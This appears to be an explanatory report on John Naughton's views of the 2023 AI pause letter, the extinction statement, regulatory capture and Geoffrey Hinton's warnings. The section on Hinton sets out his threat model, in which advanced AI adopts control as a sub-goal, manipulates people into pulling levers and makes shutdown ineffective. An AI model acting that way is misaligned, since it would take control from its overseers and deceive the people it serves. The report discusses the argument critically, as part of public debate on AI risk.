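# John Naughton on the 2023 AI pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings

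## Who John Naughton is and how he reads the technology industry

John Naughton, born in 1946, is an Irish academic and journalist who writes about technology for the Observer, a London Sunday newspaper. He was commenting on the technology industry each week in the spring of 2023, when prominent people publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. He already firmly believed that the companies involved tell stories about technology that suit their own interests.

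A profile by Cambridge University's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) describes John Naughton as a systems engineer by background and a historian of the internet. His literary agency, David Higham Associates, says he has been a weekly columnist on the Observer since 1987, was its television critic until 1995 and won a Critic of the Year award three times. He told the University of Cambridge that he had "a foot in both graves", a joke about journalism and academia that he borrowed from the Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien.

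On his website, Naughton lists his posts as senior research fellow at CRASSH, emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University, and director of the press fellowship programme at Wolfson College, Cambridge. In 2020 he co-founded the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, and he chairs its advisory committee. Although he is a critic of the technology industry, he also lists himself as an investor in technology start-ups. He was still writing his Observer column in November 2026 (Naughton, 2026, *Friday 13 November, 2026*).

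That last source is a page of his blog, Memex 1.1, named after a system for linking documents imagined by the American engineer Vannevar Bush. In 2023 the blog also went out as an email every weekday, and by 2026 three times a week. A typical edition has a photograph, a quotation, some music and a "Long Read of the Day", for which Naughton quotes a long passage by someone else and adds a sentence or two. Much of the writing about AI on Memex is therefore not his, and readers have to look for his own view in the short remarks around it and in the openings of his columns, which he reprints. Each archive page shows its editions newest first, so Naughton's *Wednesday 17 May, 2023* also includes those from the preceding fortnight.

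Naughton has never been hostile to technology itself. *Sex and drugs and serious thought* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his history of the internet, described a columnist whose "wonderment at the new medium" alternated with scorn for people who thought they could exploit or dominate it. One target at the time was Jack Straw, the British home secretary, whose surveillance bill could have sent people to jail for losing the key to their encrypted files. By 2023 Naughton directed much of his scorn at companies, but he still felt wonder at the technology. In a November 2026 column, he compared opening a chatbot to entering a huge library with a tireless librarian, but also mocked "the Panglossian world of AI boosterism".

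### The warnings and two terms

Three warnings from 2023 matter here.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, published an open letter, the pause letter, asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 1 May 2023: news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google, where he felt unable to speak freely about the technology's dangers.
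- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The definition includes disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. Mass unemployment or a long recession does not count if societies can recover.

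Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them, often in ways that harm smaller rivals. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked risks of AI, defines it as regulation turning away from the public interest and towards the interests of specific groups, and counts the generative AI industry among the groups now trying to influence the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who gave the theory its classic form, as concluding that an industry's regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". For example, if a licensing scheme makes every developer pay for expensive tests before releasing a product, a giant firm can spread the cost over millions of customers, while a newcomer may never enter the market. *Law Proofing the Future* says that capture is more likely when technology moves fast, resources are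 concentrated and officials know less than the firms, but it warns against concluding that all regulation is futile.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this process "need not be a corrupt one". A company may sincerely think the rules it proposes are good, and an official may sincerely believe its engineers are the best-informed people to ask.

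On 16 May 2023, Naughton described something very like regulatory capture, though he did not use the term and alleged no bribery. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had just reported that Ireland's data protection authority produced few draft decisions in major cases. The authority polices the big US technology firms for much of Europe because their European headquarters are in Dublin. When it did produce draft decisions, other European enforcers routinely voted to make it act more firmly. Its budget was among the five largest of its kind in the EU, so money was not the main problem. Naughton compared the arrangement to putting a mouse in charge of angry panthers. He traced it to 1958, when Ireland was a nearly failed state and its leaders decided that it should live by welcoming foreign capital. The strategy worked, but it left the country dependent on tax revenues from companies it was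 supposed to discipline.

### The review of *Power and Progress*

On 7 May 2023 the Observer ran Naughton's review of *Power and Progress*, a book by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2023). In the review's opening, which he reprinted on Memex, Naughton sets out the story he thinks a few giant corporations are selling: "what is good for them is also good for the world."

In this narrative, technology drives history towards progress, and corporations make the technology. A government that reins them in is therefore obstructing progress, and it will fail anyway, because whatever obstructs technology is "doomed to be roadkill". It follows that regulators should leave the companies free to get on with "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's phrase for new businesses wiping out old ones. Naughton thought the narrative was obviously self-serving, and he praised the book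 for demolishing one of its premises, that technology equals progress.

Acemoglu and Johnson base their rebuttal on history. In the European Middle Ages, better farming produced new wealth, but the nobility took it and built cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation. MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) reports that peasants in Britain saw no net increase in wealth between 1100 and 1300, and that life expectancy hovered around 25 years. Working people's incomes also stagnated during the first hundred years of industrialisation in England.

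These cases are evidence against what the two economists call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that when machines make production more efficient, employers will want more workers and wages will rise by themselves. Johnson explains the term in EconoFact's *The Social Bias of Technological Change* (2023). If this always happened, two centuries of better harvests would have enriched the people who brought them in. The economists argue that whether the gains spread depends on what choices are made and who makes them. Another review, the Irish Times' *Power and Progress* (2023), summarises the political half of their thesis, which is that elites use their prestige and power to shape the narrative around technology and to skew the rules of the economic game.

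English wages did rise in the end, and a modern worker lives far better than a medieval lord, as a defender of the companies could point out. Both facts are compatible with the book's argument, because progress is not automatic if technology can fail to bring it for a hundred years, which is longer than most people live.

The economist Paul Seabright (2024) raised a harder objection in his review of the book for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He wrote that people can diagnose the effects of a technology after it arrives but can hardly predict them. He thought the book stoked its readers' indignation instead of facing this problem openly. The objection weakens the hope of steering inventions towards shared prosperity, because steering requires some foresight. It weakens the part Naughton relied on much less. If nobody can foresee what a technology will do, the companies cannot promise that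 theirs will be good for the world, and nobody can confidently predict catastrophe either.

### Why he answered "No" to Ted Chiang

A week later Naughton recommended "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", a *New Yorker* essay by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, as the best thing he had read about generative AI and what it meant for most people. McKinsey is a management consultancy that works with ninety per cent of the hundred largest US companies. Chiang asks whether there is any way to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey as it grows more powerful, and Naughton thought the answer was "No".

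Chiang begins with what consultants do for their clients. *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, a post on the blog Kottke, reproduces a passage in which he recalls that the drug company Purdue Pharma used McKinsey to find ways to "turbocharge" sales of the painkiller OxyContin during the opioid epidemic. He adds that such firms helped normalize mass layoffs as a way to raise share prices. Consultants also let executives who want to do something unpleasant say that independent experts advised it. Chiang thinks AI already provides the same service when a company blames "the algorithm" that it commissioned.

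*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes Chiang's reply to engineers who might propose building AI that does what people tell it. He argues that even an entirely obedient system that repeatedly checks that it has understood its instructions could cause as much harm as McKinsey has, because McKinsey caused harm by carrying out its clients' wishes well.

Chiang compares building AI that offers only socially beneficial solutions to fighting McKinsey by founding a kinder consultancy. Large companies would keep hiring McKinsey because its advice does more for shareholder value. Similarly, somebody can always build AI that pursues shareholder value above everything else, and most companies will prefer it, so one developer's good intentions change who gets the contract but not the outcome.

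The argument builds on Chiang's earlier remark that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, he complains that people have come to confuse technology with capitalism, and capitalism with progress, so that anyone who criticises capitalism is accused of opposing both technology and progress. Naughton had welcomed *Power and Progress* for attacking a very similar confusion.

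One commenter under Schneier's post objected that Chiang treats workers and shareholders as separate groups when many people are both. That is a fair point about who ends up with the money, but it doesn't refute the argument about the kinder consultancy, which assumes only that companies buy whatever raises their returns.

A stronger objection is that Chiang's reasoning does not fully support Naughton's flat "No". Chiang shows that restraint by a single developer will not work while its customers can go elsewhere, but a law that bound every developer and every customer would stop them from doing so. Naughton gave no reason for ruling out such a law, though his account of the Irish regulator, published the next day, suggests why he might not expect much from one.

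### What this view predicts, and what it cannot decide

The corporate story in Naughton's review is that governments should keep out. His view did not change when a company seemed to say the opposite, warning that its product may be dangerous and asking for rules. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that the government might consider licensing and testing powerful AI models. Naughton (2023) reprinted his column on the hearing in *Monday 22 May, 2023* under the headline "When the tech boys start asking for new regulations, you know something's up". Regulatory capture reconciles the two positions, because a large firm that can no longer hope for an absence of rules has good reason to want a hand in writing them.

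Warnings can also serve an industry by drawing attention to the wrong danger. On 19 May Naughton recommended an essay by the philosopher Kathleen Dean Moore on the "red herrings" of oil companies. After a train carrying vinyl chloride derailed and burned in East Palestine, Ohio, public debate focused on how to make railways safer. Moore asked why anyone allowed the petrochemical industry to make millions of tons of the carcinogen every year. Naughton drew no parallel with AI, but a reader who shared his outlook could easily ask whether talk of future extinction was distracting from present harms.

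He was also sceptical about how intelligent the machines were. In the editions collected in Naughton's *Friday 26 May, 2023*, he offered an interview with the roboticist Rodney Brooks as an antidote to "current nonsense" about AI. Brooks argued that when people see a system perform one task well, they wrongly assume it has the wider competence a human would have. Brooks was talking about GPT-4, and later models have gone far beyond it. But his argument helps explain why someone in Naughton's position might have taken a warning about superhuman machines as more hype.

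Naughton's outlook implies that warnings from the industry will tend to favour remedies the industry can accept, and that listeners should ask who gains. This fits some of that spring's warnings better than others. FLI and CAIS are non-profits, and Hinton spoke after quitting his job, but heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

Self-interest cannot settle whether the warnings were true. A firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but fires still happen. Self-interest does affect how much a listener can learn from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. A disinterested expert would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. On hearing that expert's warning, the listener should move to about 31 per cent (0.08 divided by the sum of 0.08 and 0.18).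 Now suppose the warning comes from a company that gains from alarm and would raise it 90 per cent of the time in either case. The listener should stay at 10 per cent, because a warning that is equally likely whether or not the danger is real is not evidence for or against it.

By the same reasoning, a warning that goes against the speaker's own interests deserves more weight, since people seldom harm themselves to spread an alarm they think is false. But a sincere speaker can still be mistaken. A danger can also be real even when a firm's proposed remedy mainly helps the firm itself, so a senator could have believed everything Altman said about the risks and still have voted against his licences.

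Naughton called the technology companies' story of progress self-serving. That alone would not make it false, and the same applies to their warnings. The case against the story came from the historical record in Acemoglu and Johnson's book. In May 2023 there was no such record for checking claims about extinction, because they concerned machines that nobody had yet built.

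## The pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out two months apart and shared some signatories. A leading AI company would have had to halt its most important work to comply with the letter, but it could agree with the statement without changing anything it did.

### What the pause letter asked for

In the letter, reproduced in a web post titled *FLI open letter*, FLI called on all AI labs to begin the pause immediately. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. FLI said developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that they need better grounds for this confidence as the systems grow more consequential.

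In support of the pause, FLI also cited OpenAI's own recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

A pause in training would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the market. During training, a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model and adjusts it, often finding out only afterwards what the model can do. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* quotes the signatories' complaint that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could "understand, predict or reliably control". FLI wanted the labs and independent experts to spend the six months working out shared safety rules.

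### Who signed it, and what they stood to gain

More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the night of 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Academics who signed included Yoshua Bengio, director of the Mila AI institute in Quebec, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT and the philosophers Seth Lazar and Huw Price. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, signed although she worked at DeepMind, one of the labs FLI wanted to stop.

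Headlines focused on the businessmen who signed the letter, as in Fortune's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, did not sign.

University researchers had little to lose from a pause, since none of them could afford to train a system larger than GPT-4. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, described the purpose of the pause as giving research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) "a bit more time to catch up". People who do that research would naturally welcome the time, so they had a professional interest in the pause, though a much weaker one than owning a rival company.

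OpenAI had the most to lose because it was in the lead, but how much a six-month pause would have hurt the company is uncertain. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which suggests that the delay itself might have been bearable. Letting outsiders verify what the company was doing with its computers might have been a larger concession.

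The day after the news broke, Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had hardly responded. Plenty of other people did, and many were critical. Some thought FLI was too timid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI catastrophe, argued in *Time* that the world needed to shut down the scaling of AI entirely.

Aaronson remarked that many of the signatories probably agreed about little else. Gary Marcus, for example, was best known for arguing that language models were unreliable and much less intelligent than they looked, while others feared that such models would soon be too intelligent to control. Both camps could support the same halt, but they would have had trouble agreeing on when to end it, because a model could become more reliable, which would reassure Marcus, while also becoming more capable, which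 would alarm the others.

### A sentence that asked for nothing in particular

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the 22-word extinction statement in full. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement sets no deadline, proposes no measures and is addressed to nobody. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, went beyond the one sentence that the signatories had endorsed. He called for guardrails, new institutions and as much international effort as governments had put into preventing nuclear war. He also wanted action on harms that AI was already causing, such as misinformation.

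This time the heads of the leading labs signed: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The academics included Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, and Hinton, who had doubts about a pause. CAIS also recruited professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, as well as Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

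Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had therefore declined to back the pause letter, which would have stopped their work, and endorsed the extinction statement, which would not. An executive who privately thought talk of extinction was nonsense could have signed the statement almost as easily as one who was deeply worried about it, so a signature is weak evidence of what the signer believed.

The extinction statement is still informative. Few industries announce that their products might kill everyone, and a chief executive who does so invites regulation, lawsuits and awkward questions from staff. Meta's absence from the signatories suggests that signing was not an obvious commercial choice. The statement's brevity was also useful, because CAIS could not have assembled so many people behind a detailed plan. It was news that Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, thought extinction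 a serious possibility, whether or not they agreed on a remedy.

### The charge of self-interest

Memex's *Friday 14 April, 2023* collects Naughton's quotations of the day, including one for 12 April from the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I will show you the outcome." Critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement found three incentives.

Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accepted that FLI had correctly identified several risks, but thought the proposed pause smacked of hypocrisy because it would give OpenAI's rivals time to catch up. FLI set the limit at GPT-4, which was believed to be the most powerful model in existence, so the pause would have frozen OpenAI while every company behind it went on improving. A competitor nine months behind could have closed most of the gap in six months without breaking any rule.

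Musk's conduct is the best evidence for this charge, because he was preparing to compete with OpenAI when he urged it to pause. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. On 9 March 2023, about three weeks before the pause letter made the news, he incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada. He announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November.

That is a good reason to give Musk's signature no weight, but it does not prove that he was lying about the danger, which he had been warning about since 2014. Somebody who thinks an AI race is inevitable may want both to slow it down and to compete in it. Founding xAI also did not violate the letter, since the company had nothing close to GPT-4 that spring. Musk's conduct is no evidence about Bengio or Russell, who had no stake in xAI.

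Publicity was another suspected motive. In *The call for an AI halt disguises the real problems with tech*, Walsh complained that the letter "only contributes to hype about AI's capabilities". Warning that a product might outwit humanity implies that the product is remarkable. This motive doesn't explain the pause letter well, because the publicity went to OpenAI, whose chief executive hadn't signed. It better explains the extinction statement, because the people selling the technology were also warning about it.

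The most serious accusation was regulatory capture. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that Altman told the Senate hearing on 16 May that government intervention would be "critical". He proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Wheeler (2023), a former chairman of the US communications regulator, quoted the proposal as part of a mounting "drum beat" of AI executives asking for government regulation. Commentators on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, said that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was as usual recommending a process that Microsoft "could master pretty easily".

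Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed the extinction statement. Together, his testimony and the statement gave the public the message that the danger is the end of humanity and the remedy is a licence that OpenAI is well placed to get. His behaviour in Europe made this look worse. In London on 24 May he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He backed down within days. Still, he had welcomed regulation in general but balked at the specific law that was furthest along.

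Defenders of the signatories could point out that Altman's threshold would have spared small developers, but this is a weak defense because the newcomers who threaten OpenAI are the ones who grow past the threshold. A better defense is that many signatories had nothing to sell. Bengio ran an academic institute. He wrote on his website that April that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that AI had accelerated unexpectedly and changed his mind. He had spent his career developing the methods behind these systems, so the warning reflected on his own work. Academics can want attention and funding, but Bengio already had plenty of both.

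In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay comparing AI executives who asked for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He may have been right about them, but he had an interest too, because his firm invests in AI start-ups and he stood to make money if governments left AI alone.

No single commercial motive explains both the pause letter and the extinction statement, since a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI, while a licensing regime would probably have helped it. The accusation of wanting time to catch up with OpenAI applies to Musk and a few other businessmen who signed the letter. The accusation of seeking regulation that would protect their own companies applies to a few executives who signed the statement. Neither applies to most of the academics on both lists.

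### What Naughton wrote in those weeks

Naughton did not comment on the pause letter in the editions of his blog from 27 March to 14 April, or on the extinction statement in those from 30 May to 9 June. But he was writing about AI nearly every day, and some of what he wrote comes close to addressing them.

On 30 March, the morning after the letter made the news, Naughton recommended a software engineer's enthusiastic essay on what language models would do for programming. His column that Sunday, excerpted in Memex's *Thursday 6 April, 2023*, began with him "seeking a respite from the firehose of contradictory commentary". He found it in a 1990 interview in which Steve Jobs called the computer a bicycle for the mind, and he concluded that people now had "a mighty powerful bicycle". The comparison implies that users control the technology, but FLI's signatories did not describe GPT-4's successors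 that way.

Naughton disliked the term "artificial intelligence". On 5 April he wrote that it lent respectability to machine learning, a "crude planet-heating, IP-infringing technology". Five days later he ran a picture of ladders reaching for the moon to illustrate the idea that enlarging language models would "somehow" lead to superintelligent machines. He thanked Marcus for the picture and did not mention that Marcus had signed the letter. But he was not certain that the idea was wrong. On 14 April he quoted with approval the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who said that scientists could not agree even on the questions about AI and that "no-one knows yet".

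Naughton made his sharpest remark on 24 April, in an edition that appears in Memex's *Tuesday 2 May, 2023*. He called the business writer Scott Galloway "spot on about the current bleating on the 'risks' of the technology". The passage he was praising attacked governments, though the remark alone sounds like a swipe at the pause letter. Galloway complained that the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights consisted of "truisms, platitudes, and no laws", and he wanted technology companies to face regulators as strong as those that keep aircraft and medicines safe. Naughton recommended the piece to anyone "as concerned about this stuff as I am". He was irritated by talk of risk that led to no legislation. By that standard, the extinction statement would do worse than the letter, which proposed a government moratorium.

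Naughton took some grave dangers seriously. In his column of 30 April he welcomed a House of Lords inquiry into weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. On 2 May he recommended an essay on AI and democracy by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had also signed the pause letter. He said only that the essay would delight Harari's admirers and infuriate his critics.

Naughton came closest to the subject of extinction in a column on 28 May, two days before CAIS published its statement. Memex's *Friday 9 June, 2023* gives the headline as "AI will be everywhere, but its rise will be mundane not apocalyptic". Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the wording may not be his. The column explained that OpenAI had begun letting other companies build ChatGPT into their own services for a fee, which more or less guaranteed its spread. On 8 June he praised a lecture by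 the psychologist Alison Gopnik as a breath of fresh air in the "current cacophony over 'AI'". Gopnik classes language models with writing, print and libraries as ways for people to use what other people know, and thinks it is a mistake to see the models as quasi-intelligent agents.

Naughton was also impatient with the optimists. In his Memex post *Friday 30 June, 2023*, he called Andreessen "Dr Pangloss" and recommended a rebuttal by the editor of *Wired*.

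### His judgement of Sam Altman

Altman irritated Naughton more than any other signatory. When Naughton reprinted the opening of his own column on the Senate hearing, he also pointed readers to Steven Sinofsky's essay "When a Business Pleads to be Regulated". A week later he highlighted a report of Altman's talk at University College London, where Altman had said that AI would make intelligence much cheaper, that this would help poor people more than rich ones, and that the technology "will lift all of the world up". Naughton replied that Altman needed to read *Power and Progress*, since for most of the past thousand years "the rising tide mostly floated yachts".

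In Memex's *Friday 11 October, 2024*, Naughton wrote that he used to think Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the most dangerous man in the technology industry, "but that title has now passed to Sam Altman". It astonished him that people swooned in Altman's presence, especially if they had read "The Intelligence Age", an essay in which Altman predicted that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Naughton recommended Dave Karpf's attack on it in *The Atlantic*. Karpf called Altman's promises about the climate and space colonies "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking" and argued that such stories keep regulators from acting while entrepreneurs build empires.

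Naughton objected to Altman's influence and his promises of abundance, but offered no evidence that Altman had been insincere about extinction. Altman was already making such promises in 2023, when he wanted licences and was warning of extinction, not only in 2024, when he wanted money and electricity. His London talk, which was as optimistic as anything in "The Intelligence Age", took place less than a week before CAIS published the statement with his name on it. A person can consistently believe that a technology may end poverty and may end humanity, though holding both beliefs is very convenient for someone raising money to build it.

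### After the six months

Nobody paused. The six months ran out in the autumn of 2023 without a halt by any leading lab, and governments imposed no moratorium.

In October 2025 FLI tried again with a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing such systems until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, but Altman did not. FLI had replaced the pause letter's six months with conditions, which addressed the complaint that the pause had no principled end. The ban also covered systems that did not yet exist, rather than the next large training run, so a company could go on training for some time before it had to decide whether the ban applied.

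Holding back a finished model that fails its safety tests is better evidence of a company's sincerity than a signature, because the delay costs money and helps competitors. It isn't conclusive, since customers don't want an unsafe model either. It also falls well short of FLI's 2023 proposal, which was for the labs to stop together, before training, so that the careful ones would not fall behind. A company acting alone leaves its competitors free to release their own models.

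## Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google

Geoffrey Hinton was 75 when he left Google, and he had spent half a century developing the technology he was now warning about. He went to Edinburgh as a graduate student in AI in 1972. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh (2024), he said he had worked on neural networks ever since, and that for a long time they "didn't work very well".

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and it learns by changing those strengths. In the 1980s Hinton showed how an algorithm called backpropagation could train such networks. Taylor explains in *T for Transformer* that the algorithm takes the error in a network's output and passes corrections backwards through its layers. The networks of the time had only three or four layers. They could analyse data with ten or twenty features, but an image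 has millions.

Most researchers lost interest. The journalist Robert Wright, who met Hinton in those years, admits in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (Wright, 2026) he did not grasp the power of the approach. Taylor thinks the most important fact about Hinton's career may be that he helped keep the field alive for thirty years, until there was enough data and computing power for bigger networks. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that taught itself to identify common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI.

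### The joke that changed his mind

For 49 of his 50 years in the field, Hinton believed that brains were better than anything he and his colleagues could build. He expected machines to take another 30 to 50 years, or longer, to become smarter than people. In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview, he told Lazarus (2023) that he changed his mind because of PaLM, a Google large language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. He concluded that digital intelligence might be "a much better form of intelligence" than human intelligence, and that if so it would replace us. He now thought machines might overtake people in 20 years, or in five.

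Explaining one joke is weak evidence, since a model may have read many similar explanations. Hinton also had two general reasons for thinking digital systems had the advantage.

The first was how much they learned with so few connections. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion, at most a hundredth as many. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). Hinton suggested that GPT-4 might have a better learning algorithm than the brain.

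The second was copying, since a developer can run thousands of identical copies of a model and quickly share what one learns with all the others. People have to teach each other, which is slow. Hinton asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a rare condition that an ordinary doctor might never see. A model's owner can also store what it has learned and load it onto another machine if the original hardware fails.

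The argument from copying is the stronger of the two because it follows from how digital computers work. Language models are trained on vastly more text than anyone could read, but knowing more facts than a person does not make a system more intelligent. Hinton answered that a trained model could also learn new things very quickly. Taylor's other doubt in 2023 was that language models were astonishingly good at fast, intuitive thinking but could not backtrack or work through a problem before answering, both of which developers have since trained models to do.

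### From sub-goals to loss of control

People want AI systems that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Hinton argued that developers would let such systems set their own sub-goals, the intermediate steps towards a task, because this makes the systems efficient. More control helps with almost any task, so a capable system would soon adopt control as a sub-goal. He compared such a system to a baby in a high chair who keeps dropping a spoon so that its mother will pick it up. The baby is learning to control her, which will help it get everything else it wants.

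Hinton doubted that people could restrain such a system if it were much more intelligent than they were. The only case he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and evolution has wired mothers so that they cannot bear the crying. He also did not expect an off switch to help much. He explained why at a conference that May, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Models that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be very good at manipulating people, he said, so even if they could not pull levers themselves, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

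He also argued from evolution that if several advanced systems competed, the one best at copying itself would displace the rest, and being nice to humans might not help it win.

The claim about control is plausible as a tendency. More money and computing power would help with most large projects, but a system that books train tickets needs neither, and its developers can penalise it during training for going beyond the task. Hinton feared that such training would stop working on systems much cleverer than their trainers. The evolutionary argument also depends on systems copying themselves. For now, companies decide which models to run, and they have reason to pick the ones that customers find useful.

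Hinton also had more immediate worries. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his concern that fake images and text would leave people unable to "know what is true anymore", and that automation would destroy jobs. He feared that malicious people would use AI to sway elections, and that Vladimir Putin would not hesitate to build intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians. He suggested an agreement modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Hamilton pointed out that the convention had not prevented probable chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria.

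In remarks that Fortune published in March 2026, Hinton said that bad actors were already misusing AI and that this was "very different from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor". Governments have different incentives in the two cases, because a state may gain from using AI to attack a rival's computers, but no state gains from a system that nobody controls.

### Why he left Google

On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* broke the news that Hinton had quit Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton thought the article implied that he wanted to criticise Google, and he corrected it on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that "Google has acted very responsibly".

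He gave Lazarus three reasons. He was 75 and found it harder to remember the fine details that technical work requires. He wanted to praise Google, and thought people would believe him more readily if he no longer worked there. He also said that employees of any organisation censor themselves, even if nobody tells them to. He later said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that he had left to "blow the whistle", though he was not exposing any wrongdoing at Google.

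Hinton defended Google by saying that it had built chatbots early and held them back while it led the field. Once Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, he said, Google had no choice but to release its own. This is a sympathetic account from a man who had sold Google his company and worked there for a decade. It also supports his broader point that a company stays cautious only while it is ahead of its competitors.

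Hinton told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets." In both interviews he offered the excuse that somebody else would have done the work anyway.

### No chance of a pause

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, although DW's article attributed its phrase "profound risks to society and humanity" to him. He told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He told Lazarus that China would carry on if the West stopped, so he didn't think there was "any chance whatsoever of getting a pause". According to Brown, he said that halting development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, since companies and countries compete and AI has obvious benefits in medicine. He also thought that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could tell whether a company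 or country was working on AI in secret.

Hinton said the labs should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. His disagreement with the pause letter was therefore largely about what was achievable.

Hinton signed the extinction statement four weeks after his departure became public. It contained no call to stop AI development, and his remarks that month suggest why he found it easier to support than the pause letter. He said everyone was "in the same boat" because an AI takeover would be bad for all countries, so they ought to be able to cooperate on preventing it. He compared it to nuclear war, which everybody would lose. Pausing alone would give a country's rivals an advantage, whereas sharing a method for keeping AI under control would also protect the country that shared it. Governments would cooperate for this reason only if they believed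 in the danger, and a statement signed by famous scientists might help persuade them.

### Naughton's admiration

Naughton wrote about Hinton in the Observer on 7 May 2023. The sources for this report did not include that article, so Naughton's views here come from his blog.

On 8 October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel prize in physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (King's College, Cambridge, *Geoffrey Hinton (KC 1967) wins 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics*, 2024). The next day Naughton wrote on Memex that the news had made his day. He had followed Hinton's work for years, and a few months earlier mutual friends had invited him to "a long and memorable lunch" with Hinton. Naughton called him "the exact opposite of a noxious, bumptious tech bro" and admired his intelligence, his thoughtfulness and his resolution in sticking with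 neural networks when everyone else had written them off. He also admired how Hinton had coped when his wife died of cancer and left him with two young children, an experience that Naughton said mirrored his own.

Naughton returned to the prize in his column of 13 October. Its opening, reprinted in Memex's *Monday 14 October, 2024* (2024), is about computer science spreading into other disciplines. He noted that Hinton was not a physicist, and recalled that someone once introduced Hinton at a conference as someone who had "failed at physics, dropped out of psychology" and joined a field with no standards.

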